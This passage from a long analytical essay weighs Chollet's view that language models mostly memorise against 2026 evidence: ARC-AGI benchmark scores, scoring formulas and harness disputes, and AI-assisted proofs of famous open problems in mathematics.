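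A defender of Chollet could say that codebreaking methods are well known, and that Astra only applied them more patiently than people do. Church himself said that AI mostly brings persistence. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, made a similar point about another model's solution to a 370-year-old cipher, saying that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. (A reader replied with a link to a refutation of that solution, so not every reported success is secure.)

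But this defence weakens the hypothesis. Chollet told Patel that real reasoning means building a new solution out of pieces of old ones rather than fetching a ready-made one. Combining known methods to find an unknown key fits that description well. If familiarity with general methods is enough, the hypothesis now rules out little, because human codebreakers rely on familiar methods too.

The ciphers don't show that Astra learns efficiently in the sense of Chollet's formula. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because AI has too little relevant data to help solve them. Chollet cares most about the ability to work from very little data.

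### Trick questions, rewording and reversed facts

Chollet's simplest example was a trick question. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The question usually compares one kilo of each, and the model gave the usual answer despite the different numbers.

Chollet's example of the Monty Hall problem works the same way. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins two times out of three. If the doors are glass, the contestant should choose the car, but a model that has learned the famous answer may still recommend swapping.

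Chollet said in the keynote that developers had already fixed both examples by training models on them specifically. A correct answer from a 2026 model would therefore prove very little. Tests that slightly change a common task are more useful. McCoy and colleagues asked models to form acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. On this and four other pairs of tasks, every earlier model tested did much worse on at least some of the unusual versions. The early version of o1 did about equally well on both versions, scoring 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones.

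Some of the difference returned when the tasks were harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more computation on second-letter acronyms than on ordinary ones, though it got nearly all of both right.

Chollet also said that changing the names or numbers in a question can make a model get it wrong, and that any question a model gets right can be reworded so that it fails. The first claim is easy to test, but the second is almost impossible to refute, because a model that correctly answers every rewording tried might still fail on another.

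Sensitivity to wording sometimes has a simple cause. In Musawi and Lu's test, GPT-4o correctly decoded 40% of English messages at a shift of six, but just 11% when told to give only the answer. That instruction stopped it from writing out the letters one at a time, which it otherwise did. This change in wording should affect reasoning models much less.

Of Chollet's examples, the reversal curse has the best evidence that it has lasted. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", a result Chollet said surprised even him. Researchers test this with invented people, so the model can't have seen the facts before. In an example from *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the model learns that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model with the curse can then say what Barrington directed,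 but not who directed "A Journey Through Time".

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a partial remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact. The models became much better at reversing facts.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried reasoning instead. They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about what it had learned. On some problems, the model then answered about as reliably as if all the facts were in its prompt. For example, after learning that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it could work out that dogs are warm-blooded.

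Pure reversals stayed difficult. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than chance by suggesting possible answers and checking each one, but it often got the checking wrong. Models did far better with the facts in the prompt, so they can do the logic but struggle to recall a stored fact in the reverse direction. Chollet was right that this is a real failure to generalise. It matters much less when a model has the relevant document in its prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also well behind the best models of late 2026.

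### Patel's objections

In the 2024 interview, Patel mainly complained that Chollet judged people and models by different standards. He said children spend years drilling algebra before they learn calculus, and nobody says they have merely memorised it. Chollet accepted much of this, saying that most of what people learn in school is memorisation, that reasoning needs memory, and that people always use both. But he thought people can also adapt to something new on the spot, which language models can do only very weakly.

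Patel then gave an example of a model that seemed to adapt. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a dictionary and grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate it. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data. That may be true, but he had no evidence for it, and the same reply could be used to dismiss almost any success. He made a stronger argument when he pointed to his own puzzles, which were simple and new. Models should have been able to solve them if they could learn as well as Patel believed.

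Patel also asked what a programmer does at work that a model could not do by fetching templates. Chollet answered that programmers deal with novelty all the time, and that an employer would probably spot the language model on its first day. That answer looks weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Chollet also said that memorisation can automate almost anything as long as the work doesn't change. This is easier to defend, but it means conceding that AI might take over a great deal of work without being intelligent in his sense.

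One disagreement was about whether learning many particular cases can add up to learning a general rule. In the keynote, Chollet compared the way developers fix their models to whack-a-mole, saying that each fix dealt with only one question. He estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 people were writing and labelling training data full time.

Patel's counterexample was "grokking". A small network learning a kind of addition may at first memorise the sums it sees, then, after much more training, find the rule and get new sums right. A model has limited storage, and a rule takes up less of it than a long list of answers. Chollet agreed that this is generalisation, and that language models do some of it for the same reason. But he thought it would always be local, because the model was still a curve fitted to data.

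Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment bears directly on this argument because it compared two ways of fixing a model. Adding training examples that spelled out what followed from the facts helped with those facts but made no measurable difference on a separate set that had received no such treatment, as Chollet's comparison would predict. When the model was instead trained to reason about what it knew, the benefit carried over to the separate facts almost in full. Whether many cases add up to a general ability therefore seems to depend on whether the model practises answers or a way of finding them.

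### What Chollet changed after o3

Patel had said that many of his more optimistic friends agreed that scale alone was not enough, but expected companies to add deliberate reasoning within a couple of years through reinforcement learning. Chollet replied that this was the "very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI released an early version of o1 three months later and announced o3 in December 2024.

After o3, Chollet accepted that models which adapt while they are answering show some fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to handle a new kind of problem rather than recall a learned skill. This was consistent with his theory, because his harshest criticism was of models that don't adapt. In June he had complained that a language model is frozen when it answers and learns nothing from the problem. He had also praised a system that retrained a copy of its model for each new puzzle, and said the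 retraining was what made it work.

Several of Chollet's more specific claims held up less well. He said in the keynote that the models' failures were inherent in fitting curves to data with the same basic design. He also predicted that the next breakthrough would probably come from an outsider while the large companies trained bigger models, but it came from OpenAI four months later. He told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapted to something truly new. Astra's results on unfamiliar games, as ARC Prize reports them, are evidence of the kind he asked for.

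Chollet was right that progress needed a new method. He expected it to be very hard to find, but OpenAI had a version of it within months. By his own account of what was missing, this part of the path to human-level AI was easier than he expected.

Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, which Afifi-Sabet quoted in October 2026, also comes from the June 2024 interview, so he was not judging current models. He said this was because OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their best research, and because excitement about language models had drawn money and people away from other ideas. He called such models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI.

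Chollet's complaint about secrecy could be fair whether or not language models lead to AGI. His complaint that they crowded out alternatives is much weaker after o3, because language models, which he had called an off-ramp, produced the adaptation he had said was missing. Nobody can check his estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay, because that would require knowing what other researchers might have achieved with the same money.

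## The ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

Chollet's best reply to Patel was that the models of the time could not solve his puzzles, but he could not give that reply today. AI models took five years to beat ARC-AGI-1 (the first version), eleven months to beat ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months to beat ARC-AGI-3 if we count results that used developers' own memory features. The low scores of 2024 were good evidence that language models lacked an important ability. The low scores of early 2026 are harder to interpret, because they also reflected a strict scoring formula and test software that discarded some models' earlier reasoning.

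### Grids, combined rules and games

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In one typical puzzle, the first grid has green loops on a black background, and the second is the same except that the black cells inside closed loops are yellow. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, and a handful of examples is too few for the statistical methods that neural networks normally rely on.

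ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. A puzzle in this style might show shapes with different numbers of holes, and a key in the corner that pairs one hole with red and two holes with blue. The solver has to work out what the key means, count the holes, and recolour each shape. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to the foundation's technical report on its third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

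ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a game called cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern from the top left corner. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games test exploring, choosing a goal and planning, which the static puzzles did not. They use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

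### Scores and dates

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) covers the early history of the first test, and ARC Prize (2025) reviews the second test's first year. The table combines their figures with later ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the cost is the price of the whole run divided by its 55 games.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
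| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| | 2020 | Competition winner (program search) | about 20% | – |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| | 2024 | Competition entry that retrained itself on each puzzle | 53.5% | – |
| | December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% | $26 |
| | December 2024 | The same, with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Leading models | low single figures | – |
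| | Late 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software from the company Poetiq | 54% | about $30 |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
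| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | about $475 |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% | about $340 |

The competition entries are not directly comparable with the commercial models, because they must run offline on modest hardware, but they are still informative about the early years. A program that blindly tried combinations of simple operations beat GPT-3 by 20 points. Chollet wrote in 2024 that such methods could reach about 50%, at a time when GPT-4 still scored near zero.

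ARC Prize set 85% as the mark for its grand prize, which makes it a reasonable threshold for near-saturation.

| Test | Released | First score of about 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 | 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter | March 2026 | September 2026 | just over 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | none by early December 2026 | more than 8 months so far |

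Chollet's remark that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted rounds the five months up to six.

Better models account for only some of this acceleration. Few people worked on the first test in its early years, when the prize money was $20,000. By 2024 the prize money was over $1 million, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all reporting ARC-AGI scores when they released models. OpenAI had also trained the early version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. But the added attention can't explain all of the acceleration, because ARC Prize designed each new version to be hard for the best models of its day. The third version had a professional game studio and years of experience behind it, but it still lasted less time than the second.

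### What a solved puzzle costs

In December 2024, o3's cheaper mode cost about five times as much per puzzle as the roughly $5 Chollet had paid people, and its more expensive mode cost about a thousand times as much. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that by November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the cheaper mode's score for $0.49 a puzzle, and Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the more expensive mode's score for probably about $44. Within eleven months, the cost had fallen roughly fiftyfold for the lower score and a hundredfold for the higher one.

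The starting figures are estimates because OpenAI never released that exact version of o3. ARC Prize had to base them on the prices of similar models and has revised them twice. The *Addendum* uses an older estimate of $200 for the cheaper mode, which makes the fall in cost about four hundredfold.

The price fell even faster on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq's system cost about $30 a puzzle in late 2025, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points higher for $0.96 a puzzle. But Astra's $340 a game was still many times what a human player cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

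### The ARC-AGI-3 formula

The first two tests simply count correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 also measures how efficiently a system learns, by counting its moves. Thinking is free, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between one move and the next. For each level the system completes:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If people need 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. It scores 25% if it needs twice as many moves as people, and zero on a level it doesn't finish. Squaring is meant to penalize a system that wins by trying everything.

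Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. If people need 10 moves on every level, and a model finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 moves before getting stuck, its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15, or about 11%. On its own, that score would suggest the model had barely started, although it completed three of the five levels.

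To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run when a model has used five times the human number of moves on a level. In ARC Prize's own example, a model needs 100 moves where people need 10, so it would be stopped at 50 and score zero for the level. ARC Prize points out that this makes very little difference to the total, because a level finished that slowly earns so few points anyway.

Critics objected to the formula's human baseline, which at launch was the number of moves needed by the second-best player out of about ten. Someone who took one and a half times as many moves scored 44% on a level. If an ordinary player did that and also failed to finish two levels in five, they would score about 27% overall and fail a test that was supposed to be easy for people.

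ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced two scoring changes in April 2026. The human figure for each level became the median among the players who completed it. ARC Prize had found that in at least one game a lucky early choice decided who could finish in the fewest moves, so one player's luck could set the standard for everyone. The maximum score for a level also rose from 100% to 115%, which lets a player make up for one poor level with several good ones, although the total for a game can't exceed 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

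They did not address a bigger problem, the way ARC Prize presented its results. "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," it wrote in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The first number means that at least two people finished each game. The second is an average of squared efficiencies. In the human results ARC Prize has published for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. The public games are also easier than the private ones used for official scores.

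OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48% under the formula. OpenAI had a reason to want a low figure, but 48% fits well with a completion rate of 42%, since unfinished games earn some credit. An average person was therefore far ahead of every model in March 2026, but by about 48 points rather than the 100 in the announcement.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

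The games record every move, so researchers can see where a model goes wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It used AI tools to compare the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to identify what a key did without working out what it was for. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key dip the paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored zero. Eight of the eleven people who tried this game finished it.

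The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated the bucket game as a falling-sand simulation and a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout, then wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. This is quite close to Chollet's description of a model retrieving the nearest template.

The third kind of failure was winning a level without understanding why. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, and winning reinforced it. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and made no progress.

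The two models had opposite weaknesses. Opus settled quickly on one explanation and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right explanation but kept considering others and never acted on it. In a game of mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect, then raised Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as other possibilities.

A child who plays video games would avoid most of these failures. But after reading the analysis, OpenAI identified a more mundane possible cause for part of GPT-5.5's indecision.

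### The argument about harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that passes it inputs and gives it memory or tools. At launch, ARC Prize used almost no harness. It told each model that it was playing a game and should win, then asked for the next move. ARC Prize reasoned that people play without special equipment, and that testing a model with a clever harness measures the intelligence of whoever built the harness.

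ARC Prize had some evidence for this. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on all 25. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to one new game but not the other. The foundation's conclusion that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games is therefore only half right.

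On 29 July 2026, OpenAI complained that the standard set-up was not neutral. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models reason privately before each move, and that the harness discarded this reasoning afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

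OpenAI turned on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The new score was ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

Chollet accepted much of the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would not allow harnesses built for the benchmark, but he considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

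This seems the right place to draw the line, because harnesses built for the test can achieve almost any score on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Claude models reached 99% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%, though the method reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. ARC Prize leaves results from custom harnesses off its official leaderboard and ignores scores on the public games altogether. To show how little those scores mean, it released software that gets 100% by replaying human players' moves.

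### Astra's two scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness and OpenAI's adapter on its semi-private games, which companies' models can play but whose contents are not published. The standard harness gives Astra everything it needs to solve each game and carries forward any notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations. Both use the same model, and neither contains advice about the games. ARC Prize published the results for every level of reasoning effort.

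| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026) takes the sceptical view in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with its reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort, so the software mattered more than the reasoning. Constantin also points out that many news reports, including one from her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores come from different harnesses. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which is still a very large increase.

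OpenAI's argument from July also applies to Astra. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and customers use them that way, so the standard harness tests them in a setup that customers don't use. ARC Prize now reports both scores and treats them as measuring different things. The standard harness compares companies' models under identical conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

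The adapter's score is the better one to compare with people's, because the human players could remember their earlier thoughts. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a notepad would also play badly, but that wouldn't show they couldn't learn. Constantin's headline is also exaggerated, because an adapter that knows nothing about the games cannot solve them. Earlier models had memory features too, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with them on the easier public games.

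The standard score does reveal a weakness, though. Astra could have written down everything it needed but did not always do so. A worker who takes over a project from a colleague's notes depends on the colleague having done this well. The same weakness may explain an odd result in the table, where Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. A model that doesn't reason privately has to put its ideas in the visible reply, where the harness can save them.

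In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, which ARC Prize had not expected. On average it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. The human figure leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. ARC Prize found that the best models now show an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game plays it about as efficiently as people do.

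Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. In one game it invented a shorthand for sequences of changes to coloured mechanisms, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". It tracked positions, rules and unfinished plans in the same way. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed at this step of turning scattered observations into a short, correct set of rules. In a separate trial that let it run programs, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize doesn't compare that trial with the human results because the people had no computer to help them.

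### The December 2026 results

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports them along with newer scores for commercial models on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Two companies' models could therefore play nearly every game with their own memory features, which suggests that Astra's September score did not depend on one company's software. On the standard harness, Anthropic's model scored well above OpenAI's, perhaps unexpectedly. ARC-AGI-3 was not yet saturated on that harness, but the best score had risen by 18 points in three months.

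The competition had separate contests for the last two tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The organisers had guaranteed that they would pay this prize in 2026 whatever the scores, but Chen's system would also have earned it under the old rule. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that test went unclaimed.

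These results matter because the teams had no access to the big companies' models during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, which uses a freely available Chinese model compressed to fit on a few graphics cards. For the games, the model tries short series of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs, but it does not retrain on the games. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In March, the world's most expensive models had scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder credits many small improvements rather than a single trick. The system's design also includes plenty of human knowledge about the tests, which ARC Prize would not allow on its official leaderboard.

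### How much the scores prove

Of all the ARC-AGI results, the low scores on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, are the best evidence for the critics' claim that progress took more than bigger models. From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, developers made their models vastly bigger, but scores rose by only five percentage points on puzzles that take a person half a minute. A crude search program did better. These results were a strong sign that size alone would not produce the ability to handle new problems. The technical report says that even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they could not reason before answering.

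But the low scores were no guide to how long the missing ability would take to arrive. Extending the line from 5% after four years would have suggested saturation many decades later, but it came within the year. Writing about o3 that December, Chollet concluded that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were weaker evidence from the start. Recordings show that the models were bad at the games. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% reflected not only its ability but also a harness that gave it no memory and a scoring formula that squared its efficiency, and readers could not separate these effects. Any critic who quoted the score in July as the distance to human level was relying on a number that could triple if two settings were changed.

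High scores, especially on the grid puzzles, can partly reflect training on similar puzzles. While checking Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used 3 for green and 6 for magenta. Those are the correct codes for ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. A company can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own answers, and train on the successful ones, until hardly any hidden puzzle differs much from those it has trained on. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with both grid tests, by accident or on purpose, but can't say how much it raised the scores.

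Small specialised systems can also solve many ARC-AGI puzzles. In 2025 a network with 7 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the size of a language model, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another, with 76,000 and no training before it saw each puzzle, scored 20%. Nobody thinks either is close to human-level AI. A high score is the strongest evidence of progress towards human-level AI when it comes from a general model whose developers did not prepare it for the test.

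ARC Prize tried to restore that condition in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games deliberately different from the public ones. The safeguard isn't perfect, because nobody outside a company can check what its model practised on. Still, Astra's result is hard to attribute to preparation, because the model had to discover each game's rules and goal, and did so in fewer moves than people who had also never seen the game. In late 2025, ARC Prize argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was tied to what a model already knew about a subject. Astra's success counts against that claim, and ARC-AGI-3 is about the best test of it anyone has built, because the games have no words, symbols or familiar conventions.

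ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI, partly because the game worlds are narrow. The foundation has also always treated its tests as ways of finding what AI still can't do, so saturating one shows only that this particular gap has closed.

Chollet gave a more demanding standard in his post on o3. He wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. By that standard, one more puzzle that people find easy and Astra cannot do would keep the question open. The foundation has turned to invention for its fourth test, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. If it did so because it can no longer find easy tasks that defeat the best models, Chollet's standard is closer to being met than the foundation's verdict on Astra suggests.

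## Whether AI can solve problems nobody has solved

Critics have long said that language models cannot invent, an ability ARC Prize plans to test in its fourth test. In their view, a model only recombines what it has seen. Chollet argued in August 2024 that models depend entirely on familiar material. If so, they cannot solve an open problem, because it has no known solution. Others simply thought such results were a long way off. In July 2025, after AI reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, Willison (2025) posted a comment on his blog about whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon". The comment's answer was "Obviously not", though it allowed that the obstacles might fall soon, and the proof came sixteen months later.

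Between May and December 2026, AI systems solved or helped to solve several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proofs are correct and refute the critics' original claim. But people contributed much more to some of the proofs than to others, and the strongest evidence comes from a field where a computer can check the answer.

### Three proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one line. If this is true, mathematicians can estimate very precisely how many primes there are up to any given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model, Claude.

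The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The code could still have proved the wrong statement, or a checker could have had a bug. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both problems within a day. They used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several independently written checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that further checks at the University of Waterloo found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

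Alpöge had secretly planned since his student days to work on the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might help, according to the announcement quoted in Borretti (2026), *Re*. In the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge set out to combine two very different ideas from a simplified setting and found the right place to try them on the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

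He gave one example. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial equals zero at the same point. An equivalent for whole numbers is hard to find, because it would mean something like differentiating them. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

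The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

People still dispute who deserves credit. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks what counts as an AI discovery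 when so much human research came first. None of this affects whether the proof is right. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, which needs no outside force. They reached it with a great deal of help from AI.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question mathematicians had asked for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. Rotating a ball is a simple example of such a mapping, because the rotation moves most points but maps the ball's axis onto itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that month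 on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

### Counting the solved problems

Companies choose which successes to announce, so three famous proofs might make AI look more capable than it is. This is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis than for the others, because people had named it in advance as a test of advanced AI. Counting how many problems AI solves from a fixed list gives even better evidence.

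djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months before early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem and not how hard it is, and some of the 32 solutions came from people who used AI heavily. Even so, neither of these weaknesses could account for such a large jump.

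In the same analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. This is evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which would suggest fast searching more than deep reasoning. There was reason to suspect this in July, when Alpöge used a Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem covered in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The invariant subspace result is also a counterexample.

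The figure is similar for OpenAI's largest release. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 21% were counterexamples. OpenAI said that 63%, or about 234, were full solutions. At the time, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

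The Riemann proof still surprised informed people. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their forecasts. But Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. They had also been too cautious about AI at the olympiad.

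### Whether the ideas are new

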